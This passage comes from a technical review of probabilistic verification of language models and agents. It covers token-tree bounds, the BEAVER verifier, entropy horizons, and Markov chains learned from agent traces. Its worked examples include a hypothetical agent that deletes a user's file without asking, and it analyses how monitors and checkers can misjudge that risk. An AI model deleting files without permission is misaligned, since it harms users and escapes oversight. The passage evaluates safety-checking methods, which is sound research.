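For the version trained on 70% of parts, the probability of a misordered plan in the chain is zero, and the average pruned probability is 0.026. Taking the violation as the property to bound gives K = 0 and D = 0.026, so the probability of a violation is at most 0.026. Spieker and colleagues say that a zero doesn't prove that violations are absent. They also call the reported bounds conservative, but that applies to desirable properties, for which a lower bound is the cautious figure, and not to violations, which need an upper bound.

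A violation rate of 0.026 would be one plan in 38, which is a weak assurance for a factory. Direct sampling would need about 115 plans with no violations to establish the same limit at 95% confidence. Unrolling is better here because it runs the network only once for each kept prefix, fewer than 20 times in a typical chain, and its bound is certain.

Spieker and colleagues tried to tighten the bound with a refinement loop that ranks the pruned branches by probability, reopens the top five and runs PRISM again. They ran five rounds on 50 parts per version, aiming to get the pruned probability below 0.001, but no version's median came near that. The median fell from 0.027 to 0.021 for the 70% version and from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1% version.

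Lower thresholds did not help much either. On 200 parts, with τ at 0.01% and ρ at one in a million, pruning still removed about 1.9% of the 70% version's probability. Spieker and colleagues call this remainder irreducible, which seems too pessimistic. A plan has roughly 15 tokens and the vocabulary has 53, so there are about 800 ways to depart from the main plan once. If each departure has a single likely continuation, following all of them would take perhaps 10,000 runs of a tiny network. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the same calculation gives 750,000 departures and some 10 million runs of a large network.

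### Molecules

The second study used a GPT-2 model with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, trained on a database of molecules. The model writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents each one as a string of characters. Spieker and colleagues gave it 200 short beginnings, such as a single carbon atom, and used the chemistry program RDKit to check whether each complete string describes a possible molecule.

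The chains had 13,150 states on average and 37,397 at most. Extraction averaged 485 seconds per prompt on a laptop, and PRISM took another 43 seconds. All 200 runs finished. Spieker and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can handle larger vocabularies, and the results support that claim in terms of computing time.

The intervals are much less encouraging. For 90 of the prompts, the chain contained at least one chemically valid molecule. On these, the average probability of a complete string was 0.248 and that of a valid molecule was 0.084. The four outcomes add up to 1, so the other three had an average probability of

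$$1 - 0.248 = 0.752.$$

By the theorem, the true average probability of writing a valid molecule is between 0.084 and 0.836. The upper bound would be lower if much of the 0.752 came from strings that broke the format's rules, but Spieker and colleagues don't report that share.

They attribute most of the gap to the 20-token limit and suggest raising it. Their own figures make this hard to believe. The average truncated probability over all 200 prompts was 0.018. Even if all of it came from the 90 prompts, their average would be 0.04, out of a total of 0.752. The truncated probability could exceed the share pruned for low probability only if about two thirds of the model's output broke the rules of the notation, which seems unlikely for a model trained on real molecules. The more natural explanation is that there are a great many possible molecules, most of them individually too improbable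 to survive the pruning.

This also affects the main finding, that about 66% of the probability of complete strings goes to impossible molecules. The figure is 1 − 0.084/0.248, so it covers only strings that finish within 20 tokens and have a probability of at least 0.0001 each. Typical molecules may be longer and each less probable, and the model may handle them better or worse. The chains do prove that, on these 90 prompts, the model writes an impossible molecule with an average probability of at least 0.248 − 0.084 = 0.164.

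For the other 110 prompts, the chains contained no valid molecule, and Spieker and colleagues conclude that the model never produces one. But their theorem implies only that the probability of producing one is at most the diverted probability.

### How entropy limits the horizon

Pruning by ρ prevents state explosion. Two different prefixes of the same length can't both begin the same answer, so the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length add up to at most 1. At most 1/ρ of them can therefore have a probability of ρ or more. With ρ = 0.0001 and a limit of 20 tokens, the tree keeps at most 10,000 prefixes per length and 200,000 in total, regardless of vocabulary size. *BEAVER* proves the same bound for its own search.

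Pruning limits the state explosion but can make the probability interval very wide. Suppose a model always chooses evenly among three tokens and never stops early. After eight tokens there are 6,561 prefixes, each with a probability of about 0.00015, and the program keeps them all. After nine there are 19,683, each with a probability of about 0.00005, and the program prunes every one. The resulting chain has nearly 10,000 states, yet for any property of complete answers, the checker can report only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

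Real models don't choose evenly, but entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, plays the same role. An entropy of h nats per token is equivalent to an even choice among $e^h$ tokens, so 1 nat corresponds to about 2.7. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) extends a classical result of information theory to language models. In the form that Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use, it says that for a long text sampled from the model, the average negative log-probability per token is almost always close to the average entropy along that text. A typical prefix of t tokens therefore has a probability of about $e^{-ht}$, which falls below ρ when

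$$t > \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{h}.$$

For ρ = 0.0001 and h = 1, this point comes after 9.2 tokens. Beyond it, the tree omits most of the text the model generates.

Yang and colleagues measured the effective number of choices per token, $e^h$, for several models and tasks. The table lists horizons calculated from some of their figures.

| Task and model | Choices per token | Entropy in nats | Tokens until ρ = 10⁻⁴ | Tokens until ρ = 10⁻⁶ |
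|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, before alignment training | 4.05 | 1.40 | 7 | 10 |
| Stories, after alignment training | 2.17 | 0.77 | 12 | 18 |
| Science questions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 0.25 | 37 | 56 |

Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences, makes its output more predictable. This lengthens the horizon, but not enough to cover ordinary answers. At 0.25 nats per token, a typical 500-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-54}$. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Yang and colleagues left out the least likely tokens when sampling and used a lower temperature for the science questions.

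Lowering ρ extends the horizon only slightly but can greatly increase the number of prefixes. At 1 nat per token, reducing ρ a hundredfold extends the horizon by 4.6 tokens and allows up to 100 times as many prefixes at each length.

The formula describes typical text, so it can be wrong about a particular prompt. For example, a model might give one stock answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise write something different every time. The tree would then keep the stock answer, however long. Yang and colleagues also found that entropy usually falls as the text gets longer, though unexpected new information can raise it.

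### Searching in the best order

Replacing crude pruning rules with a better search doesn't remove the horizon. The *BEAVER* verifier always expands the most probable unfinished prefix, and stops when none has a probability above a tolerance ε. It adds the probability of everything unresolved to the upper bound. Its developers prove that no other method that builds the tree one prefix at a time can reach a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model. So any computation still needed is due to the model's distribution, not the order of the search.

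They tested it on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For the smallest, Qwen3-4B, they measured how the average width of the interval shrinks as ε falls, on answers of up to 32 tokens:

| ε | Width, secure code | Model runs per prompt | Width, toxicity | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

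Each tenfold reduction in ε takes five to seven times as many runs, and most of the uncertainty remains. If the average width for secure code kept shrinking at the last step's rate, reaching 0.01 would take about 80 million runs per prompt, for text of at most 32 tokens.

This matters for safety because the verifier can fail to certify refusals. In one experiment, a reasoning model considered toxic requests before answering them, and it decided to refuse in 301 cases. The verifier certified only one of those answers as safe, meaning non-toxic with probability at least 0.9. It certified nine as risky and left 291 undecided. The answers may well have been harmless, but the method can't prove it because a model can phrase a refusal in very many ways, each with too little probability for the verifier to resolve.

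Violations are easier to certify because some occur early. Under the rule in these tests, a text that contains a toxic phrase is a violation however it continues, so the verifier can count the whole branch as a violation without finishing it. For one model, Gemma-3-12B, it certified 281 of 300 adversarial toxicity prompts as risky and only one as safe.

### Tasks short enough to check

A verifier can realistically reach a definite verdict when the output is short, has a fixed structure and leaves the model little choice. The outputs of the well-trained planning models fit this description, as do answers to requests for an email address. In *BEAVER*'s privacy test, answers had at most 16 tokens, and the interval's average width ranged from 0.004 to 0.043 across models, after only 15 to 26 model runs per prompt. For Qwen3-4B, the verifier reached a verdict on all 300 prompts. For about half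 of them, it found that the model leaks a real address with a probability above 0.1.

An operator can also make a task easier to check by restricting how the system samples. With a temperature of 0.7 and only the most likely tokens allowed, the average width for Qwen3-4B's secure-code answers fell from 0.248 to 0.011, and the number of undecided prompts fell from 144 to 9. Greedy decoding allows only one answer per prompt, so the width is zero and the operator can check the property by generating and reading that answer.

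## Checking Markov models built over coarse states of language models and agents

Many of the failures people worry about are actions. For example, an agent (a language model that works on a task by calling tools) might delete a file without asking the user. It may write thousands of tokens first, far more than a search through its token probabilities can follow. Some researchers therefore build Markov chains whose states describe the agent's situation, such as "has a plan" or "has run the tests". A chain with ten such states can directly express a property such as whether the agent deletes a file without asking, and a model checker can evaluate it in under a second. But each state covers an enormous number of different texts, and the chain assigns the same probabilities to what happens after each of them.

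### From recorded runs to a probability

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds such chains for simulated household robots controlled by a language model. One example rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

An expert first chooses predicates, which are statements that are true or false at any moment. The three used here are that the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. They allow at most 2³ = 8 states, and the expert can rule out combinations and moves between states that make no sense. A program then records runs of the robot, called traces, translates each moment into a state, and counts the moves between states. In the example chain, 31 of the 184 moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" lead to a state with the stove on, so that move has a probability of about 17%.

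Some possible moves never occur in the recorded runs. To avoid treating them as impossible, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues smooth the counts:

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + \alpha k_i}.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state i to state j, $n_i$ is the total number of moves from i, and $k_i$ is the number of moves from i that the expert allows. α is set to 1, which amounts to adding one imaginary observation of every allowed move. PRISM then computes `P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]`, the probability that the robot never reaches an unsafe state from its current state.

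Smoothing can determine the answer when failures are rare. Suppose that 30 recorded runs all finish safely. Without smoothing, the probability of failure is zero. With smoothing and a single working state that can repeat, finish or fail, it is 1/32, or about 3%. If the same runs pass through ten working states in a row, each of which can lead only to the next or to failure, it is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{10} \approx 27\%.$$

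The data are the same in all three cases. Taken alone, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

### What researchers have used as states

The earliest of these studies, *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), applied the clustering that others had used on recurrent networks to the activations of three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For one of these models, each token's activations consist of 131,072 numbers. *LUNA* first compressed them to between 3 and 2,048 numbers, then divided the compressed space into clusters or a regular grid.

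Agents make this easier because they leave a log of their actions. In AgentGuard, which Koohestani (2025) tried on a program-repair agent, the developer names the states by hand, for example "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug". The model is a Markov decision process, a Markov chain with choices. It leaves the agent's choice of tool open and gives probabilities only for what happens after each tool call. *TriCEGAR*, a follow-up by Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), learns the states with a decision tree. The tree splits situations by the questions that best predict the next tool call, such as whether the agent has written any files.

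In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) use the simplest definition of a state, the agent's last action. An agent with 20 kinds of action therefore gets an automaton with 21 states, including the start state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces TraceToChain, a program that clusters an agent's steps into types such as planning, reflecting, retrying and calling a tool, and adds final states for success and failure.

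| System | States | Data | What it computes | Quality of prediction | Formal bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUNA | 200 to 600 clusters, or 125 to 5.8 × 10¹¹ grid cells | 164 to 11,484 items per dataset | how abnormal a text looks | mean AUROC of 0.55 to 0.70, by task | none given |
| ProbGuard, household robots | 8 to 32 in timing tests | 30 runs per task | probability of staying safe | no separate test of the predictions | error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, but only with 530 to 100,000 runs |
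| AgentGuard | 5 named stages of a repair | not given | highest probability of a fix, expected number of cycles | not given | none |
| TriCEGAR | number not given | 1,000 normal runs, 1,000 test runs with injected anomalies | highest probability of success, lowest probability of failure | found anomalies, with many false alarms | none |
| Last-action automata | 7 to 43 | twelve public datasets | next action, risk of failure | AUROC up to 0.94 | about 693 runs to find every move that occurs in at least 1% of runs |
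| TraceToChain | 5 or 6 | 200 artificial runs to fit and 200 to test, for each of seven agent types | probability of success within a number of steps | largest error 0.053 | intervals for each probability |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 0.5. It measures only how well the scores rank the cases. A model that gives every failing run a risk of 2% and every successful run a risk of 1% has a perfect AUROC, but its probabilities are far too low for the failing runs. A high AUROC is therefore useful for deciding which runs to inspect, but it doesn't justify a verdict such as "fails with probability at most 0.01".

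The LUNA figures are weaker evidence than they look. The averages include only the settings in which normal and abnormal texts differed significantly, which were between 20% and 64% of the 180 settings, depending on the task. For false answers and faulty code, the score is the average of the labels attached to the states that the text passes through. It does not use the transition probabilities, so reordering the states would not change it. These results may show that activations contain information about errors, but they do not test whether a Markov chain describes the model.

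Koohestani and colleagues compute the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools and describe such bounds as conservative, but the lowest probability can understate the agent's risk. Suppose that one tool leads to failure with probability 0.01 and another with probability 0.5, and that the agent picks the second 90% of the time. The agent fails with probability 0.451, while the lowest probability is 0.01. A cautious check would use the highest probability, 0.5.

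### Two histories in one state

All of these chains rely on the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. There is little reason to expect this to hold exactly, because a transformer can attend to everything in its context, but a cluster of current activations leaves out the keys and values stored for earlier tokens.

Suppose an agent cleans up a folder. In half of its runs it asks the user about a file and then makes a plan, and in the other half it makes a plan without asking. After planning, it either deletes the file or leaves it alone. There are two versions of this agent:

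| Agent | Deletes after asking | Deletes without asking | Deletes after planning, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 2% | 46% |
| Reckless | 2% | 90% | 46% |

The careful agent's users usually agree to the deletion, and the agent nearly always leaves the file alone if it has no answer. The reckless agent's users usually refuse, but the agent deletes the file when it doesn't ask.

If the state is the last action, both histories lead to the same state, "plan", and both agents produce exactly the same chain. The property is

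`P=? [ !"ask" U "delete" ]`

which is the probability of deleting the file without having asked first. The model checker returns 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23 for both agents. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 for the careful agent and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the reckless one.

More data would not help, because a million runs would give the same 0.23. The chain gets the overall probability of deletion right for both agents, as a chain counted from complete runs always does. It gives wrong answers when the property depends on the order of events, or when it is used to estimate the risk partway through a run.

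Adding the predicate "has asked" splits the planning state in two and gives the right answer for both agents. But the developer has to know that this predicate matters, and each further predicate can double the number of states. Ten predicates give up to 1,024 states, while 30 runs of 20 steps provide only 600 moves to count. If the log records "has asked", TriCEGAR's decision tree would probably find it, because the predicate's value predicts the next tool call. If both kinds of run opened the file before diverging, the tree would be less likely to separate them at the planning stage.

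A Markov decision process avoids part of the problem, because its highest and lowest probabilities still hold when the agent's choices depend on its whole history, as long as the outcomes of tool calls depend only on the state. In this example, though, asking and deleting are both the agent's choices, so the highest probability of deleting without asking is 1 and the lowest is 0 for both agents.

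Deadlines cause a similar error. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to a driving simulator that uses no language model, with rules such as stopping within 100 time steps of seeing a yellow light. They add a countdown to the state, but the chain's probability of stopping doesn't change as the countdown runs. Suppose every car stops after exactly 50 steps. Counting transitions gives a stopping probability of 1/50 per step, so the chain predicts a probability of $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, of missing a deadline that every car meets.

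This may explain some of ProbGuard's false alarms in the simulator. When the monitor raised an alarm for predicted safety below 0.3, it flagged none of the safe scenarios. With a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 75% of them, and with 0.7 it flagged all of them. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to estimation error. They call the predicted probabilities well calibrated, but don't compare them with how often violations followed.

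### Testing the Markov assumption

The standard test compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state may depend on the last two states. TraceToChain computes

$$\Delta = 2(k_2 - k_1) - 2(\ell_2 - \ell_1),$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of free probabilities in the two chains and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the logarithms of the probabilities they give to the recorded runs. It keeps the simpler chain if Δ is positive, meaning that the better fit of the larger chain doesn't justify its extra probabilities. It also checks whether successful runs finish about as quickly as the chain predicts.

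On artificial data, the two tests together accepted all 30 collections of runs from a true Markov chain and rejected all 15 from a second-order chain. The check on finishing times rejected none of the 15. It also uses only successful runs, so a chain could pass even if its probability of failure were badly wrong.

Comparing first-order and second-order chains can also miss dependences on earlier states. If the agent asks the user and then takes three other steps before planning, the last two states no longer show whether it asked. The test needs a lot of data, since a second-order chain with six states and two outcomes has 252 free probabilities, compared with 42 for a first-order chain. If a dependence as strong as the one in the deletion example occurred once per run, the test would need roughly 220 runs to detect it most of the time. With ProbGuard's 30 runs, it would almost certainly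 accept the wrong chain.

A narrower but much more sensitive test is to divide all visits to a state according to whether an earlier event that matters for the property happened, then compare what happens next. Thirty runs of the careful agent would show about 14 deletions in the 15 runs where it asked and none in the 15 where it didn't, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. A check that doesn't divide the visits would find nothing wrong, because new runs would confirm that 46% of visits to the planning state end in deletion.

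None of these studies shows that the assumption holds for real agents. The 0.053 error in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* comes from artificial runs generated by a Markov chain, so it shows only that TraceToChain can recover a chain where one exists. The public records of real runs lacked the step-by-step detail that TraceToChain needs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name the assumption as a threat to their results but report no test of it. They also note that their sample-size bound does not cover errors from a poor choice of states.

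Song and colleagues tried states that combine up to three consecutive grid cells, but they treated the number of cells as a setting to tune. Cho and colleagues found that knowing the last action reduces the entropy of the next one by 51% to 68%. That is a strong regularity, but it doesn't show how much knowing the action before that would help. They also describe a predictor that uses longer histories, and if it predicted better, that would be evidence against the Markov assumption.

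Koohestani and colleagues plan to split a state whenever the model checker finds a violation that no recorded run supports. They haven't implemented this step, and it would not fix the deletion example. About ten times in 1,000 runs, the careful agent deletes a file without asking. The log therefore contains the violation, so this step would not split the state, even though the model gives the violation the wrong probability.

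### Errors in the labels

A log records a tool call exactly, but it usually takes judgment to tell whether the agent asked for permission or whether an answer is true. Song and colleagues used language models to judge code summaries and answers to general questions. They attached the verdict on the whole answer to every state the model passed through while producing it, so a false answer also counts against the states corresponding to its harmless words.

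Small labelling errors accumulate over a run. If a labeller wrongly marks 1% of safe steps as violations, about 40% of safe 50-step runs will appear to contain one. If it misses one violation in five, the estimated violation rate will be a fifth too low, and the traces won't show the error.

Random labelling errors also break the Markov assumption, even if the true situations satisfy it. When the current label may be wrong, the previous label gives more information about the true situation. A hidden Markov model allows for such errors. Song and colleagues tried hidden Markov models, but plain Markov chains took the top five places on every task.

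In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) check security rules rather than learned chains. They include detector errors when computing an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the limit holds however those errors are correlated. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of leaks of personal data. Both miss the same leak 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if they always miss the same leaks, so a guarantee has to use 5%. The calculation still needs the detectors' error rates, which someone has to measure on cases with known answers.

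### When the agent changes

A learned chain describes the agent that produced the runs. ProbGuard's household runs used GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero with a particular prompt template. A new model, prompt, temperature or tool can change any of the chain's probabilities.

Cho and colleagues have some evidence that the structure is more stable. They built one automaton from the runs of four language models on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and it could fully replay each model's runs. They conclude that the tools and tasks shape the possible sequences of actions more than the language model does. This is plausible, but runs from all four models went into the automaton, so the result doesn't show what a fifth model would do. Replaying a run also checks only that the automaton contains each move, so two agents could use the same moves even if one fails in 1% of runs and the other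 in 30%.

The automaton can also lack the moves that matter most for safety. Cho and colleagues drop any move that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state. This removes clutter, but it would also remove an unauthorized deletion that happened only once.

Updating the chain as new runs arrive is a slow way to capture changes in the agent if old runs keep their full weight. Suppose an agent failed in 10 of 1,000 runs before an update and in 10 of 50 runs after it. The combined rate is 20/1,050, or 1.9%, although the current agent fails about 20% of the time. TriCEGAR has this weakness because it periodically rebuilds its model from a log that keeps the old runs. Discarding the old runs removes the bias but leaves only 50 observations, which give a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 34% for the failure rate.

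After updating the agent, a developer can often keep the predicates but has to collect new runs to estimate the transition probabilities. The developer can measure how often the agent fails directly from those runs, without the chain. The chain is useful for estimating the risk of failure partway through a run, but that estimate can be badly wrong if the state leaves out something important that happened earlier.
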